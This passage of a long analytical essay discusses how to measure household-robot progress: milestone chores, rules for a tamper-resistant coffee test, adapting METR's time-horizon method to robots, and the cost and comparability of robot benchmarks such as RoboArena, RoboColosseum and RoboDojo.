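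On the other reading, Holson had learned that his tasks did not measure what he intended. He had chosen them to be impossible for a robot with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch, but he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such a robot could do. A medal therefore showed that the existing method could do more than he had thought. It did not show that robots had gained the abilities he was looking for, so he needed other tasks to test for those.

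The second reading is more convincing because someone who wanted to explain the success away would be unlikely to respond to the first results as Holson did. He let the medals stand, kept the unclaimed ones open, called the speed of progress exciting, and became more optimistic about home robots.

The first reading is still right that "too easy" doesn't suit tasks that the robots failed almost half the time. It would be more accurate to say that the first set counts in full as a prediction of how fast robots would improve, which robots beat, but that it failed as a test of touch and finger control. The second set could fail in the same way if someone finds an unexpected trick for hammering nails, and Holson admits that he is less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

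### Training for the test

A milestone task is most informative when nobody has prepared for it. Suppose a robot with broad household skills has a 90% chance of turning a sock inside out without special training, and a robot with narrow skills has a 5% chance. A success is then 18 times as likely from the broad robot, so it is good evidence of broad skill. Now suppose the makers of the narrow robot spend a day recording people teleoperating it with socks, and its chance rises to 80%. A success is then only about 1.1 times as likely from the broad robot (0.90 ÷ 0.80), so it does little to distinguish the two.

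Every robotics company could see from Holson's list which 15 chores would get attention. Robotera picked three to compete on. Machine Heart calls these three the "core tasks", a category that does not appear in Holson's rules.

A task that companies train for can keep some of its value as a marker if they report how much training it took. Robotera, for instance, claimed to have used about a third fewer examples for the sock task than Physical Intelligence. If a later robot needs five examples, and another needs none, that would be a sign of broader skill even though everyone knows about the task. But this measure leaves out earlier training. A company could include thousands of examples of the sock task in its general training data and then truthfully report that it had added five.

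Preparation also matters because people want a general robot to handle changing conditions. Understanding AI argues that conventional automation already covers most of the tasks that justify a large effort on their own, leaving mostly work where the objects and the room keep changing. Companies currently look for jobs that vary too much for conventional machines but not too much for their own robots, and many humanoid deployments fall into a few categories, such as packing boxes and folding clothes. The tasks in successful demonstrations are therefore partly selected because they suit the method.

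Keeping the objects and homes secret until the test would stop a company from rehearsing with them. The effect could be large. A version of Sunday's folding model without broad training did well in familiar settings but would have failed most of its attempts in homes kept secret this way.

Secrecy has limits, though. If everyone knows the task is coffee, a company can still train on every common coffee machine, so a pass would show that its robot can handle new kitchens, but not new chores. A secret also lasts for only one visit, because the robot's cameras record the kitchen as it works. And if each company gets different homes, one may get easier kitchens by luck. The organisers could avoid this by sending all the robots to the same homes in the same week and forbidding retraining between visits, but they would have to find a week that suited everyone.

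### A coffee test that is hard to claim early

The following rules would make it difficult to announce too soon that a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

| Clause | Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | An outsider draws 20 occupied homes by lot from a pool of volunteers and keeps the addresses secret until the robot arrives | Finding volunteers, moving the robot, and replacing every home after the trial |
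| Trials | The robot gets one attempt in each home and must succeed in at least 18 | A robot with a 90% success rate would fail the test about a third of the time |
| Time limit | One hour from the front door to a cup served in another room | Some slow robots that people would find useful fail |
| Permitted help | The householder may answer questions; nobody touches the robot or the equipment, steers the robot or rewords its instructions | Trivial mishaps count as failures |
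| Footage | The organisers publish one continuous recording of each visit at normal speed, with a clock in view | Householders lose some privacy, and the company shows its rivals how the robot works |
| Witness | Someone with no stake in the result times and scores every attempt | About two weeks' pay for trained staff, at two homes a day |
| Failures | The company registers the date and the version of its software beforehand, and publishes every result, even if it abandons the trial | Bad publicity, which may put companies off entering |

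Testing a robot in ten homes might be enough for a forecasting question, but a public milestone will attract repeated attempts. A robot with a 52% success rate would succeed in at least nine of ten homes about 1.5% of the time. If 20 companies entered such robots, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be 26%. If the test required 18 successes in 20 homes, each robot's chance would fall to about one in 2,600, and the chance that any of the 20 passed by luck would fall below 1%.

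A pass would show, at 95% confidence, that the robot succeeds in more than about 72% of homes like those in the pool. That is well short of the reliability an owner would want, and showing a failure rate below 1% would take hundreds of trials. Allowing one attempt per home spreads the trials over as many homes as possible, but after a failure nobody will know whether the robot was unlucky or could never have managed that kitchen.

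Some kitchens will have a broken coffee machine or no coffee. To check for this, a person who has never seen the kitchen could try to make a cup after the robot has finished. If the person can't do it either, the organisers replace the home. This adds a visitor to every trip, but the robot then only has to do what a human guest could have done. At a guess, a guest would need about ten minutes, so the one-hour limit gives the robot six times as long. A robot as slow as the slowest ones in Holson's games would still run out of time.

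The ban on rewording instructions keeps the test from partly measuring an engineer's skill at wording them. In the air fryer experiment that BusinessGhana reported, better wording alone turned almost constant failure into almost constant success. The robot should therefore get the same opening request in every home, in words that the company chooses before it knows the homes.

The ban on remote steering would exclude some robots that customers might be happy with. Understanding AI expects some of the first home robots to rely heavily on teleoperation. A company that sells such a robot could still enter and report how often its staff stepped in, as long as it did not claim a pass.

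Footage isn't enough to enforce a ban on human operators. A viewer caught Tesla using one because the operator stood close enough for a glove to enter the frame, but an operator in another city would not appear on camera. Cutting the robot off from the internet would rule out a distant operator, but it would also exclude robots whose software runs on remote computers. A second witness at the company's offices is probably a better solution, though it would double the staff needed.

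Holson relied on a single judge and on videos that the teams filmed themselves. This cost almost nothing, but an official body would be more convincing. According to Robots and Startups, its author is working with the US standards agency NIST and others on humanoid challenges for a robotics conference in Santa Clara in December 2026. Such an event could provide neutral witnesses, but everyone would test robots in the same convention centre, so somebody would still have to arrange the 20 homes.

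The last clause needs almost no money but is probably the hardest to get companies to accept. A company that posts its own video chooses what people see, but in this trial it might have to publish 20 recordings of its robot getting lost, spilling water and giving up. Few would volunteer for that unless a prize, a large customer or a rival's entry made it worthwhile. The organisers could make it easier by publishing several companies' results on the same day, so that none would have to be the first to show its failures.

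## Calculating a task time horizon for robots

Even a carefully run coffee trial in 20 homes would measure only one chore. For software agents, METR combines results from many tasks into one number, the time horizon, and compares it across models. A similar number for robots would put towel folding and egg frying on the same scale and show how fast robots are improving at chores in general. But the method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine, and many physical tasks don't fit that pattern.

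### How METR measures software agents

METR starts by finding out how long its tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions as the AI. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so one very slow person doesn't raise the figure much.

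METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *P* is 50%. The average β on METR's software tasks is about 0.6, so the odds of success fall by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, each time the task's length doubles.

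An agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its success rate reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds. The owner of a home robot would probably care more about the 18-second figure than the one-hour horizon. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

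A 50% success rate can also be an average of tasks a system always completes and tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The split might be even sharper for robots, because a gripper that is too wide for a sleeve will fail on it every time.

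METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that an agent can replace with 50% success. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work by itself, but METR notes that agents usually finish much faster than people. Robots are usually slower, so one with a ten-minute horizon might spend an hour on a chore that takes a person ten minutes.

METR now has trouble measuring the longest horizons. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that the agent fails, and the newest models fail few of the tasks it has. In January 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. (It corrected an error in its calculations in March.) Its set of 228 tasks included only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. In May it added a notice that measurements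 above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

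Horizons also look shorter outside the test set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and nine minutes, respectively, on the companies' own work. He puts the estimates derived from METR's tasks 33 and 41 times higher. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments, but they alone are hard to credit for such a large gap. A robot's horizon measured in a tidy laboratory would probably be shorter in a real home too.

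### Self-driving cars and other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares horizons across several kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks instead of new experiments. Where a benchmark reported only an overall percentage, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage, given estimates of how long the tasks take people.

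Time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. In a sample of failures on one computer-use benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, although the agents had planned the steps in detail. A robot can fail in a similar way, by locating a mug but fumbling the handle.

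Self-driving is the closest of these domains to robotics. For Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, METR used the average distance between disengagements (when the driver takes over). The figures came from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. To convert distance into human driving time, it assumed 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and it treated an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

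If disengagements come at a constant average rate, once every *k* minutes, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). Setting this to 50% gives:

*t* = *k* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × *k*

For example, 100 miles between disengagements, 50 of them in cities, would take 150 minutes at the assumed speeds, which gives a horizon of about 104 minutes.

Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. People may switch the software on only in conditions they know it can handle, which would bias the data. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. The estimate is therefore a better measure of Tesla's product than of self-driving in general.

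A forecast for robots depends heavily on which of these domains they resemble. If a robot's horizon is now one minute and doubles every 20 months, it will be eight minutes in five years. If it doubles every four months, as METR found for recent software agents, it will be about 546 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. METR suggests that domains with horizons of seconds or minutes may reach days or weeks within five years. But it studied very few such domains, so it doesn't know whether they will catch up or stagnate.

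METR also included RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The resulting estimate appears to be the closest thing to a published time horizon for robots, and nobody seems to have published one for physical robots doing household chores. METR assumed that each of the 18 RLBench tasks it used would take a person as long as the recorded demonstration, which lasts only seconds. It listed task-by-task results among the data it still wanted, to check whether the longer tasks were harder. Without those results, nobody can tell from this estimate whether a time horizon makes sense for robot arms.

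### Claude's coffee horizon

A time horizon for making coffee comes from an informal LessWrong experiment in which a language model directed a person around a kitchen. The model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, received photos from the person's phone and replied with instructions. It mistook a Thermos mug for a French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, though a jar of instant coffee stood beside the cocoa. It also settled for boiling water in a saucepan because it had not seen the kettle, which was on a counter it never asked to look at.

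One reader counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without human help. The reader guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in an unfamiliar house. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, that is one every 2.3 minutes of human work, and the formula from the driving example gives:

*h* = ln 2 × (7 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.6 minutes

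At the same rate, Claude would complete a seven-minute task without such a mistake about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

Three mistakes are very little data, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 33 seconds to about eight minutes. The seven-minute duration is a guess, and it includes time for milk and sugar, which the person never asked Claude to help with. Still, a horizon of 20 minutes seems unlikely, because the chance of three such mistakes in seven minutes would then be about 0.2%.

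Someone later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and got coffee in six minutes, with one small omission that the model corrected when asked. That is much better, but it barely narrows the range of possible horizons. If the model made no unrecoverable mistakes in work that takes a human seven minutes, the 95% upper limit on its rate of such mistakes is about three per seven minutes. The horizon could still be as low as 1.6 minutes, the same as the best estimate for Claude. The kitchen was also next to the entrance, so GPT-5.5 did not have to find it.

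Both experiments tested planning and recognition but not physical skill. The person working with Claude opened the cupboards, poured the water, and handled a lighter with an awkward locking slider. When Claude confused the stove's burners, the person moved the saucepan to the lit one. A robot could make all of Claude's mistakes as well as physical ones, such as dropping the mug. But a robot can look around continuously, while Claude had to ask for each photo.

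### Whether longer tasks are harder

METR found that the time horizon works poorly for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than one about a short video. It therefore left such benchmarks out of its main analysis, using a rule that excludes a domain if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

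A long task is harder than a short one if it has more steps and each step is about equally likely to go wrong. In physical work, some steps are much harder than others. If a robot has a 50% chance of getting a key into a lock, it will fail at that single step half the time. If another task has 100 easy steps, each with a 99.9% success rate, the robot will complete all of them about 90% of the time. The longer task is easier for the robot because none of its steps is as hard as inserting the key.

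Some acts are difficult because they are short. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) describes a set of robot tasks with strict time limits, including one in which the robot has to catch a ruler within about a quarter of a second on average. Automated methods struggled with the set in real time, partly because computation used up the available time. Human operators scored 85.4% overall and 67.2% on tasks that started suddenly, such as the ruler catch.

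For some benchmarks, METR lengthens the human time to allow for people who fail. Even if only two people in three caught the ruler, this adjustment would raise the task's length to just 0.4 seconds, so it would still be among the easiest tasks on METR's curve.

The results so far don't rise and fall with human time either. The times below are rough guesses, except for the ruler.

| Task | Time for a person | What robots have shown |
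|---|---|---|
| Catch a falling ruler | 0.26 seconds | Belongs to a set that automated methods struggle with in real time |
| Use an unfamiliar key | 5 seconds | Significant limits in the lab |
| Fold a crumpled t-shirt | 20 seconds | 309 successes in 312 attempts in new homes |
| Deliver food over 500 metres | 6 minutes | Pilot deployment |
| Cook a simple meal | 25 minutes | No robot has learned a new meal from a few examples |

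Cooking fits METR's assumption, since it takes longest and robots are still bad at it. But the t-shirt takes longer than the key and is much easier for a robot. The delivery takes longer than either, and robots already do it outside the laboratory. Five tasks are too few to test the assumption, and researchers tested them in very different ways. A proper check would be to run the same robot on a hundred or so tasks and calculate β.

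Most chores are of a length that could make a robot's time horizon misleading even if the assumption held as well as it does for software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, extra human time made almost no difference to difficulty. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If physical tasks have the same flat range, it includes both making coffee and cooking dinner, and a small improvement could move a robot's horizon from one to the other. It is unknown whether physical tasks have a flat range or, if they do, where it lies.

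*The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a more basic doubt about whether task length captures the differences between more and less capable people. The doubt seems stronger for physical work. A surgeon and someone who packs boxes may both work eight-hour shifts, but the surgeon's individual movements are more difficult.

Robot researchers would also have to decide whose time to use. METR times people who are new to a project, so the equivalent for coffee would be a guest in an unfamiliar kitchen, who needs longer than the owner. Another option is to time a person teleoperating the robot, which would account for what its arms and grippers can do. But the result would depend on the controls. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), scooping salt took an average of 37 seconds with the best of four control systems and 67 seconds with the slowest.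 Using the slowest system would nearly double the task's length and so increase the horizon without any improvement in the robot's software.

Errors in human times may affect estimates of growth less than estimates of the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which is a possible source of bias. If errors affected robot data in a similar way, researchers could be more confident about how fast robots were improving than about their horizon in minutes.

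### One minute, two hours or 14 hours of napkins

A horizon also depends on what counts as one task. Dyna's robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, at 60% of a person's speed, according to the company. A person would need about 14.4 hours for the same work, or about a minute per napkin. The horizon could therefore be about a minute if each napkin is a task, or 14.4 hours if the whole run is one task. A minute is almost certainly too long for folding a napkin, but the estimate is good enough to show how far the possible horizons differ.

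| What counts as the task | Calculation | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| One napkin | 14.4 hours ÷ 850 | About 1 minute |
| As many napkins as the robot has even odds of folding without an error | 115 napkins × 1 minute | About 2 hours |
| The whole run | 24 hours × 0.6 | About 14 hours |

The 115 comes from solving 0.994ⁿ = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.994 ≈ 115. This assumes errors are independent. If a person takes 20 seconds per napkin, the three figures become 20 seconds, 38 minutes and 4.7 hours.

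METR's own rule supports the first reading, because it requires each task to be a coherent unit of work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Work on napkins can be divided just as easily. In a typical long software task, by contrast, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

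The robot succeeds at one-minute tasks far more than half the time, though, so one minute is only a lower bound on its 50% horizon for this sort of task. METR's method for benchmarks with only an overall score, assuming a β of 0.6, would give a fourth answer of about six hours. But METR warns that the method can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks, and six hours is hundreds of times longer than the tasks here. Folding napkins, however reliably, doesn't show whether the robot could do a six-hour task that can't be split up.

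A robot that succeeded in half its attempts to use an unfamiliar key would have a time horizon of about five seconds on that task. The napkin robot's horizon would be about 10,000 times as long if its whole run counted as one task, although folding a napkin the same way all day is arguably easier to automate.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to adopt METR's rule and exclude repetition. A researcher could ask whether several people could share the work without ever speaking to each other. They could fold a basket of clothes this way, so folding would count as a series of short tasks. Cooking a meal mostly can't be divided like this, because someone has to taste the sauce before adding salt and have the pasta ready at the same time as the sauce.

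This would make many household horizons short. Tidying a living room can take half an hour, but most of that time is spent putting away objects one by one. A robot that could tidy the whole house might therefore have an unimpressive-sounding horizon of one minute. METR's own self-driving estimate might also be too long under this rule, since another driver could take over after any junction knowing little about the earlier ones.

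Excluding repetition also doesn't help with keys and rulers. For these, it would be better to calculate a separate horizon for each kind of skill, such as planning, handling objects and moving around. Success rates can vary widely by kind of task even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Broken down by type of work, their success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models and 25% for writing the code that runs them. Epoch AI similarly points out that AI systems with a measured horizon of about an hour had not taken over writing emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write.

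Separate horizons would also show what holds a robot back. If planning errors and handling errors occur independently at constant rates, the rates add up, and the combined horizon *h* follows from the two separate ones:

1 ÷ *h* = 1 ÷ *h*(planning) + 1 ÷ *h*(handling)

A robot with a planning horizon of one hour and a handling horizon of one minute has a combined horizon of 59 seconds. If its planning horizon grew to ten hours, the combined horizon would rise by less than a second. Someone who tracked only the combined horizon would miss the improvement in planning, and might be surprised when better handling suddenly made the robot much more useful.

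The categories are hard to choose. Keys and t-shirts both involve handling objects, so a single horizon for handling would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If researchers divide the category further, each part will contain fewer tasks. At some point it makes more sense to report a percentage for each kind of task, as METR recommends when length and difficulty are only weakly related.

The third option is to measure the time between interventions, as METR did for Tesla. This suits work that has no natural end, such as an afternoon of tidying, and it shows how often an owner will have to help the robot. It also doesn't require fitting a curve to tasks of different lengths. However, the time has to be converted to how long a person would take to do the same work, because otherwise a slower robot would seem more reliable. A robot that runs for 50 minutes between interventions at a fifth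 of a person's speed has done only ten minutes of human work.

*Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a similar measure from CALVIN, a test in which a robot follows a chain of instructions. The measure is the average number of subtasks the robot completes in order before its first error. Adding up the human times for those subtasks would give something like a time horizon, though it could never exceed the human time for the whole chain. As with METR's task set, the measure stops being useful once robots regularly finish the chain.

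The two measures treat errors differently, because the first error doesn't always lead to an intervention. *RoboTeam* (2026) notes that a robot allowed to retry can fail many times and still finish a task correctly, so the paper reports completed tasks separately from the share of steps that failed at least once. If the robot dropped a sock and picked it up again, that would count as a failed step but not as an intervention.

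Dyna's run shows the opposite problem. Press coverage reported no human intervention, so the roughly five bad folds would not count. With no interventions in 14.4 hours of human work, the 95% lower limit on the horizon would be about 3.3 hours (ln 2 × 14.4 ÷ 3). This estimate would be useful to a hotel that could accept a few badly folded napkins, but not to one that checked them all.

The time between interventions also depends on the people around the robot. A nervous owner will step in sooner than a patient one, and some will never notice the robot's mistakes. Owners will also learn which jobs not to give the robot, as Tesla's drivers may switch the software off before a difficult junction. The average time between interventions would then rise even if the robot had not improved.

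## Whether robot tests can supply the data for an index

An index of robot progress needs comparable results every year, whether it counts minutes of human work or percentages. METR can collect such results for software agents because it can give the same tasks to an old model and a new one on the same day. Robotics researchers now run large tests too, and one of the biggest finished in late October 2026. But most of these tests rank the systems available at the time, which doesn't show how much robots have improved since an earlier year.

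### Why robots are hard to track

An index needs tasks that stay the same, the same test procedure for old and new systems, measurements of how long each task takes a person, and enough trials to tell improvement from luck. All of these are harder to get with robots than with software, where much of the work is copying files.

A robot's score depends on its body as well as its model. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on four robots: a cheap single arm, a research-grade arm, a pair of arms and a humanoid. They set five tasks for each robot, fine-tuned every model on the same 100 demonstrations per task, and planned 25 trials of each. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 came first on the cheap arm but fourth on both the research-grade arm and the pair of arms.

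Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.24 for the four rankings. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so knowing which model was best on one robot hardly helped predict which would be best on another. Each robot had its own tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. On the humanoid, no model completed a task in any of the 625 trials, which included folding a towel and loading clothes into a washing machine.

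Fine-tuning makes it unclear which system the index is tracking. On the research arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five models when Nguyen and colleagues gave them no training on the test tasks, and first when they did. The two tests used different tasks, so training may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, the organisers of an index would have to decide beforehand whether to allow fine-tuning. If they allowed it, they would have to fine-tune the old models again whenever they changed the robot or its cameras, and the retrained models would not be quite the same systems that received the earlier scores.

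Old robots also disappear. A company can keep a copy of a model indefinitely, but arms wear out and manufacturers stop making parts for them. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves the software half of this problem by requiring teams that want a verified place in its ranking to publish the trained model and its code. Someone could then rerun the systems of 2026 in 2030 if the same arms still worked. No outsider could do that with Sunday's Memo or Figure's humanoids unless the companies agreed.

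Someone also has to reset the scene the same way for old and new systems. Chen and colleagues lay a picture of the intended starting layout over the live camera image, and the evaluator moves the objects until the two match. This works well for mugs and blocks but would work badly for a heap of laundry.

The time a person takes to do the tasks by hand is the easiest of these things to collect, but none of the large tests appears to publish it.

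### The main candidates

Comparing robot systems only in pairs is one way to deal with differences between laboratories. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, organised such a test at seven universities, all using the same type of research arm on a movable table. An evaluator sets up a scene of their choice, writes an instruction, and runs two systems one after the other without knowing which they are. The evaluator then records which did better and why, and how far each one got.

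Atreya and colleagues turned 612 comparisons of seven systems into a rating θ for each. Their method extends a standard formula for the chance that one system beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

To check the result, the researchers also ran all seven systems on every task, which took 4,284 runs. The paired comparisons matched the resulting ranking better than the usual single-site test did.

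The rating formula uses only the difference between two systems' ratings, so if every system improved by the same amount, the ratings could stay the same. Keeping an old system in the pool would give the organisers a fixed point of comparison, but once new systems beat it every time, further wins would add little information. The evaluators also choose the tasks, and Atreya and colleagues expect the tasks to keep up with what robots can do, which keeps the comparisons interesting but hides progress.

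Nguyen and colleagues used paired comparisons on a much larger scale, collecting 5,699 in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, with up to 30 full-time operators. Besides the five vision-language-action models, they tested three general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) as agents that control the robot. None of the eight had practised the tasks. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of the six task categories.

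Their ratings also take difficulty into account. If θ is a system's ability and β is a task's difficulty, then:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is close to METR's curve, except that difficulty is based on the results and the evaluator's rating from 1 to 10 instead of the time a person needs. A robot index could use this measure to avoid the problem of tasks like using a key, which takes a person five seconds but defeats most robots. The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

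Some tasks would have to be repeated for the method to work across years, though. Each of the 5,699 comparisons used a different task, so the estimate for any one task comes from one run by each of two systems and one person's opinion. Evaluators may also start to rate a chore as easier once they have seen many robots do it, which would shift the scale without anyone noticing.

The tests with fixed tasks are smaller. Chen and colleagues use three types of two-armed robot and 18 tasks, such as hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger and packing a backpack. Each system gets ten trials per task, and three people score every recording without knowing which system it shows. As of July 2026, the best of ten systems was π0.5, with a success rate of 12.8%. Experienced people controlling the same arms remotely succeeded every time. Few other tests include this check, which is useful because it shows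 that the arms could do the tasks and that the software was at fault.

Another way to remove differences in hardware is to let everyone use the same machines over the internet. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such service for testing models on real robots, from the companies Dexmal and Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues also offer remote tests, but they don't let companies run the official ones. Any shared site can hold only a limited number of tasks and rooms, however, and the record ends if the site's owner closes it.

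Simulation would solve most of the practical problems, since software can reset a kitchen instantly and rerun an old system on the same simulated robot. The BEHAVIOR household challenge builds on a set of 1,000 simulated everyday activities, which makes it the closest of these tests to the chores that people use as milestones. But success in simulation may not carry over to a real kitchen. Chen and colleagues tested ten systems both ways, and InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation but second on real robots. The simulated and real tasks didn't match, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, a simulated index would need regular checks against real robots before anyone could trust its trend.

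With ManipulationNet and NIST's assembly boards, laboratories test their own robots on identical physical objects. A peg and a hole will be the same size in 2036, so this is probably the best way to keep tasks constant. But the robots and the staff running the trials still differ between laboratories, and a board of pegs, gears and connectors is a better guide to factory work than to laundry.

| Test | Tasks | Trials | Best result | Main weakness for an index |
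|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Chosen by evaluators | 612 comparisons | A ranking only | Tasks change as robots improve |
| RoboColosseum, no task training | 5,699, none repeated | One run per system in each comparison | At most 13% in any category | No fixed tasks |
| RoboColosseum, fine-tuned | 20 | 25 per task | 93.6% on a pair of arms, 0% on a humanoid | Five tasks per robot |
| RoboDojo, real robots | 18 | 10 per task | 12.8% | Few trials, at a fixed workstation |
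| RoboDojo, simulation | 42 | Usually 150 per task | 8.8% | Uncertain link to real robots |

π0.5 scored 93.6% on the easier test and 12.8% on the harder one, both times controlling two-armed robots after fine-tuning with 100 demonstrations per task. The easier test included opening a drawer and using a dustpan. An index created in 2026 would start near its ceiling if it used the easier test and near zero if it used the harder one.

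### When the milk boils over

In most of these tests, nothing in the scene changes until the robot acts. A mug stays on the table while the software decides what to do, so a slow system isn't penalized as long as it finishes within the time limit. In many chores, though, things change while the robot is deciding. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, the November 2026 benchmark that includes the falling ruler, also has slower tasks, such as turning off the heat before milk boils over and attaching a handle before the glue dries.

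The benchmark is a simulation in which time keeps passing while the system computes. It tests only general-purpose models acting as agents. When the simulation ran in real time, all eight combinations of model and control method scored 0%.

The researchers then counted only a fraction of the thinking time, while leaving the robot's movements at normal speed. One agent, built on GPT-6.1 Sol, rose to 23.3% when each second of thinking counted as a tenth of a second, and to 46.1% when it counted as a hundredth. That was still far below the 85.4% that human operators scored in real time.

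The delays explain much of this. The agent took an average of about 12 seconds per decision, not counting time spent waiting on the model provider's servers. In the tasks that begin without warning, the robot had an average of 2.2 seconds to act. The zeros may include some nearly finished attempts, because most tasks gave no credit for partial progress. But a nearly finished attempt to stop a pan of milk from boiling over would fail in a real kitchen too.

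GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on the test. It had the highest estimated rating on the research arm in Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons but scored 0% here in real time. A vision-language-action model decides much faster, so it might do better on the timed tasks than an agent that beats it on the untimed ones.

An index that includes tasks in which speed matters would rise when computers get faster, even if the robot's decisions were no better. Someone who wants to track intelligence might object to that, though someone who just wants the chore done wouldn't.

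### What the trials would cost

Suppose one robot succeeds at a task 50% of the time and another 70% of the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (*power*) and at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (*significance*). The number of trials each robot needs is:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93

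Telling a robot that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time would take about 388 trials of each. That is roughly four times as many as it would take to tell 50% from 70%, because the difference is half as large. With the 25 trials per task that Nguyen and colleagues used, a test would detect the difference between 50% and 70% only about 30% of the time, and with ten trials, about 14% of the time.

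The time per trial varies enormously. Chen and colleagues completed 180 trials in 202 minutes, including resets, or about 67 seconds each. At that pace, 93 trials of one task would take an hour and three quarters, and 30 tasks would take about 52 hours. But they used short tasks at a purpose-built workstation. If a household trial takes ten minutes, including the reset, the 30 tasks would take:

30 × 93 × 10 minutes = 465 hours

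That is nearly 12 working weeks for one robot, and the robot it is compared with needs the same again.

Ranking systems takes less work than measuring how good they are at each task, but it still takes a lot. Nguyen and colleagues needed about 1,100 randomly chosen comparisons before 90% of the pairs of systems were in their final order on average, and about 4,750 to reach 95%. In a separate analysis, choosing the most uncertain pairs reduced the number needed for 90% from roughly 1,000 to between 400 and 500. This method would help an index only in deciding which systems to compare, since the fixed tasks would still need their trials.

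An index can reduce the number of trials much further if it doesn't try to draw conclusions about single tasks. Eight trials on each of 30 tasks make 240 trials, which would take 40 hours at ten minutes each. They would provide very little evidence about whether a robot can use a key, but the average over all 30 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of at most about six percentage points, and two systems about 13 points apart would usually be distinguishable.

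### The smallest index worth having

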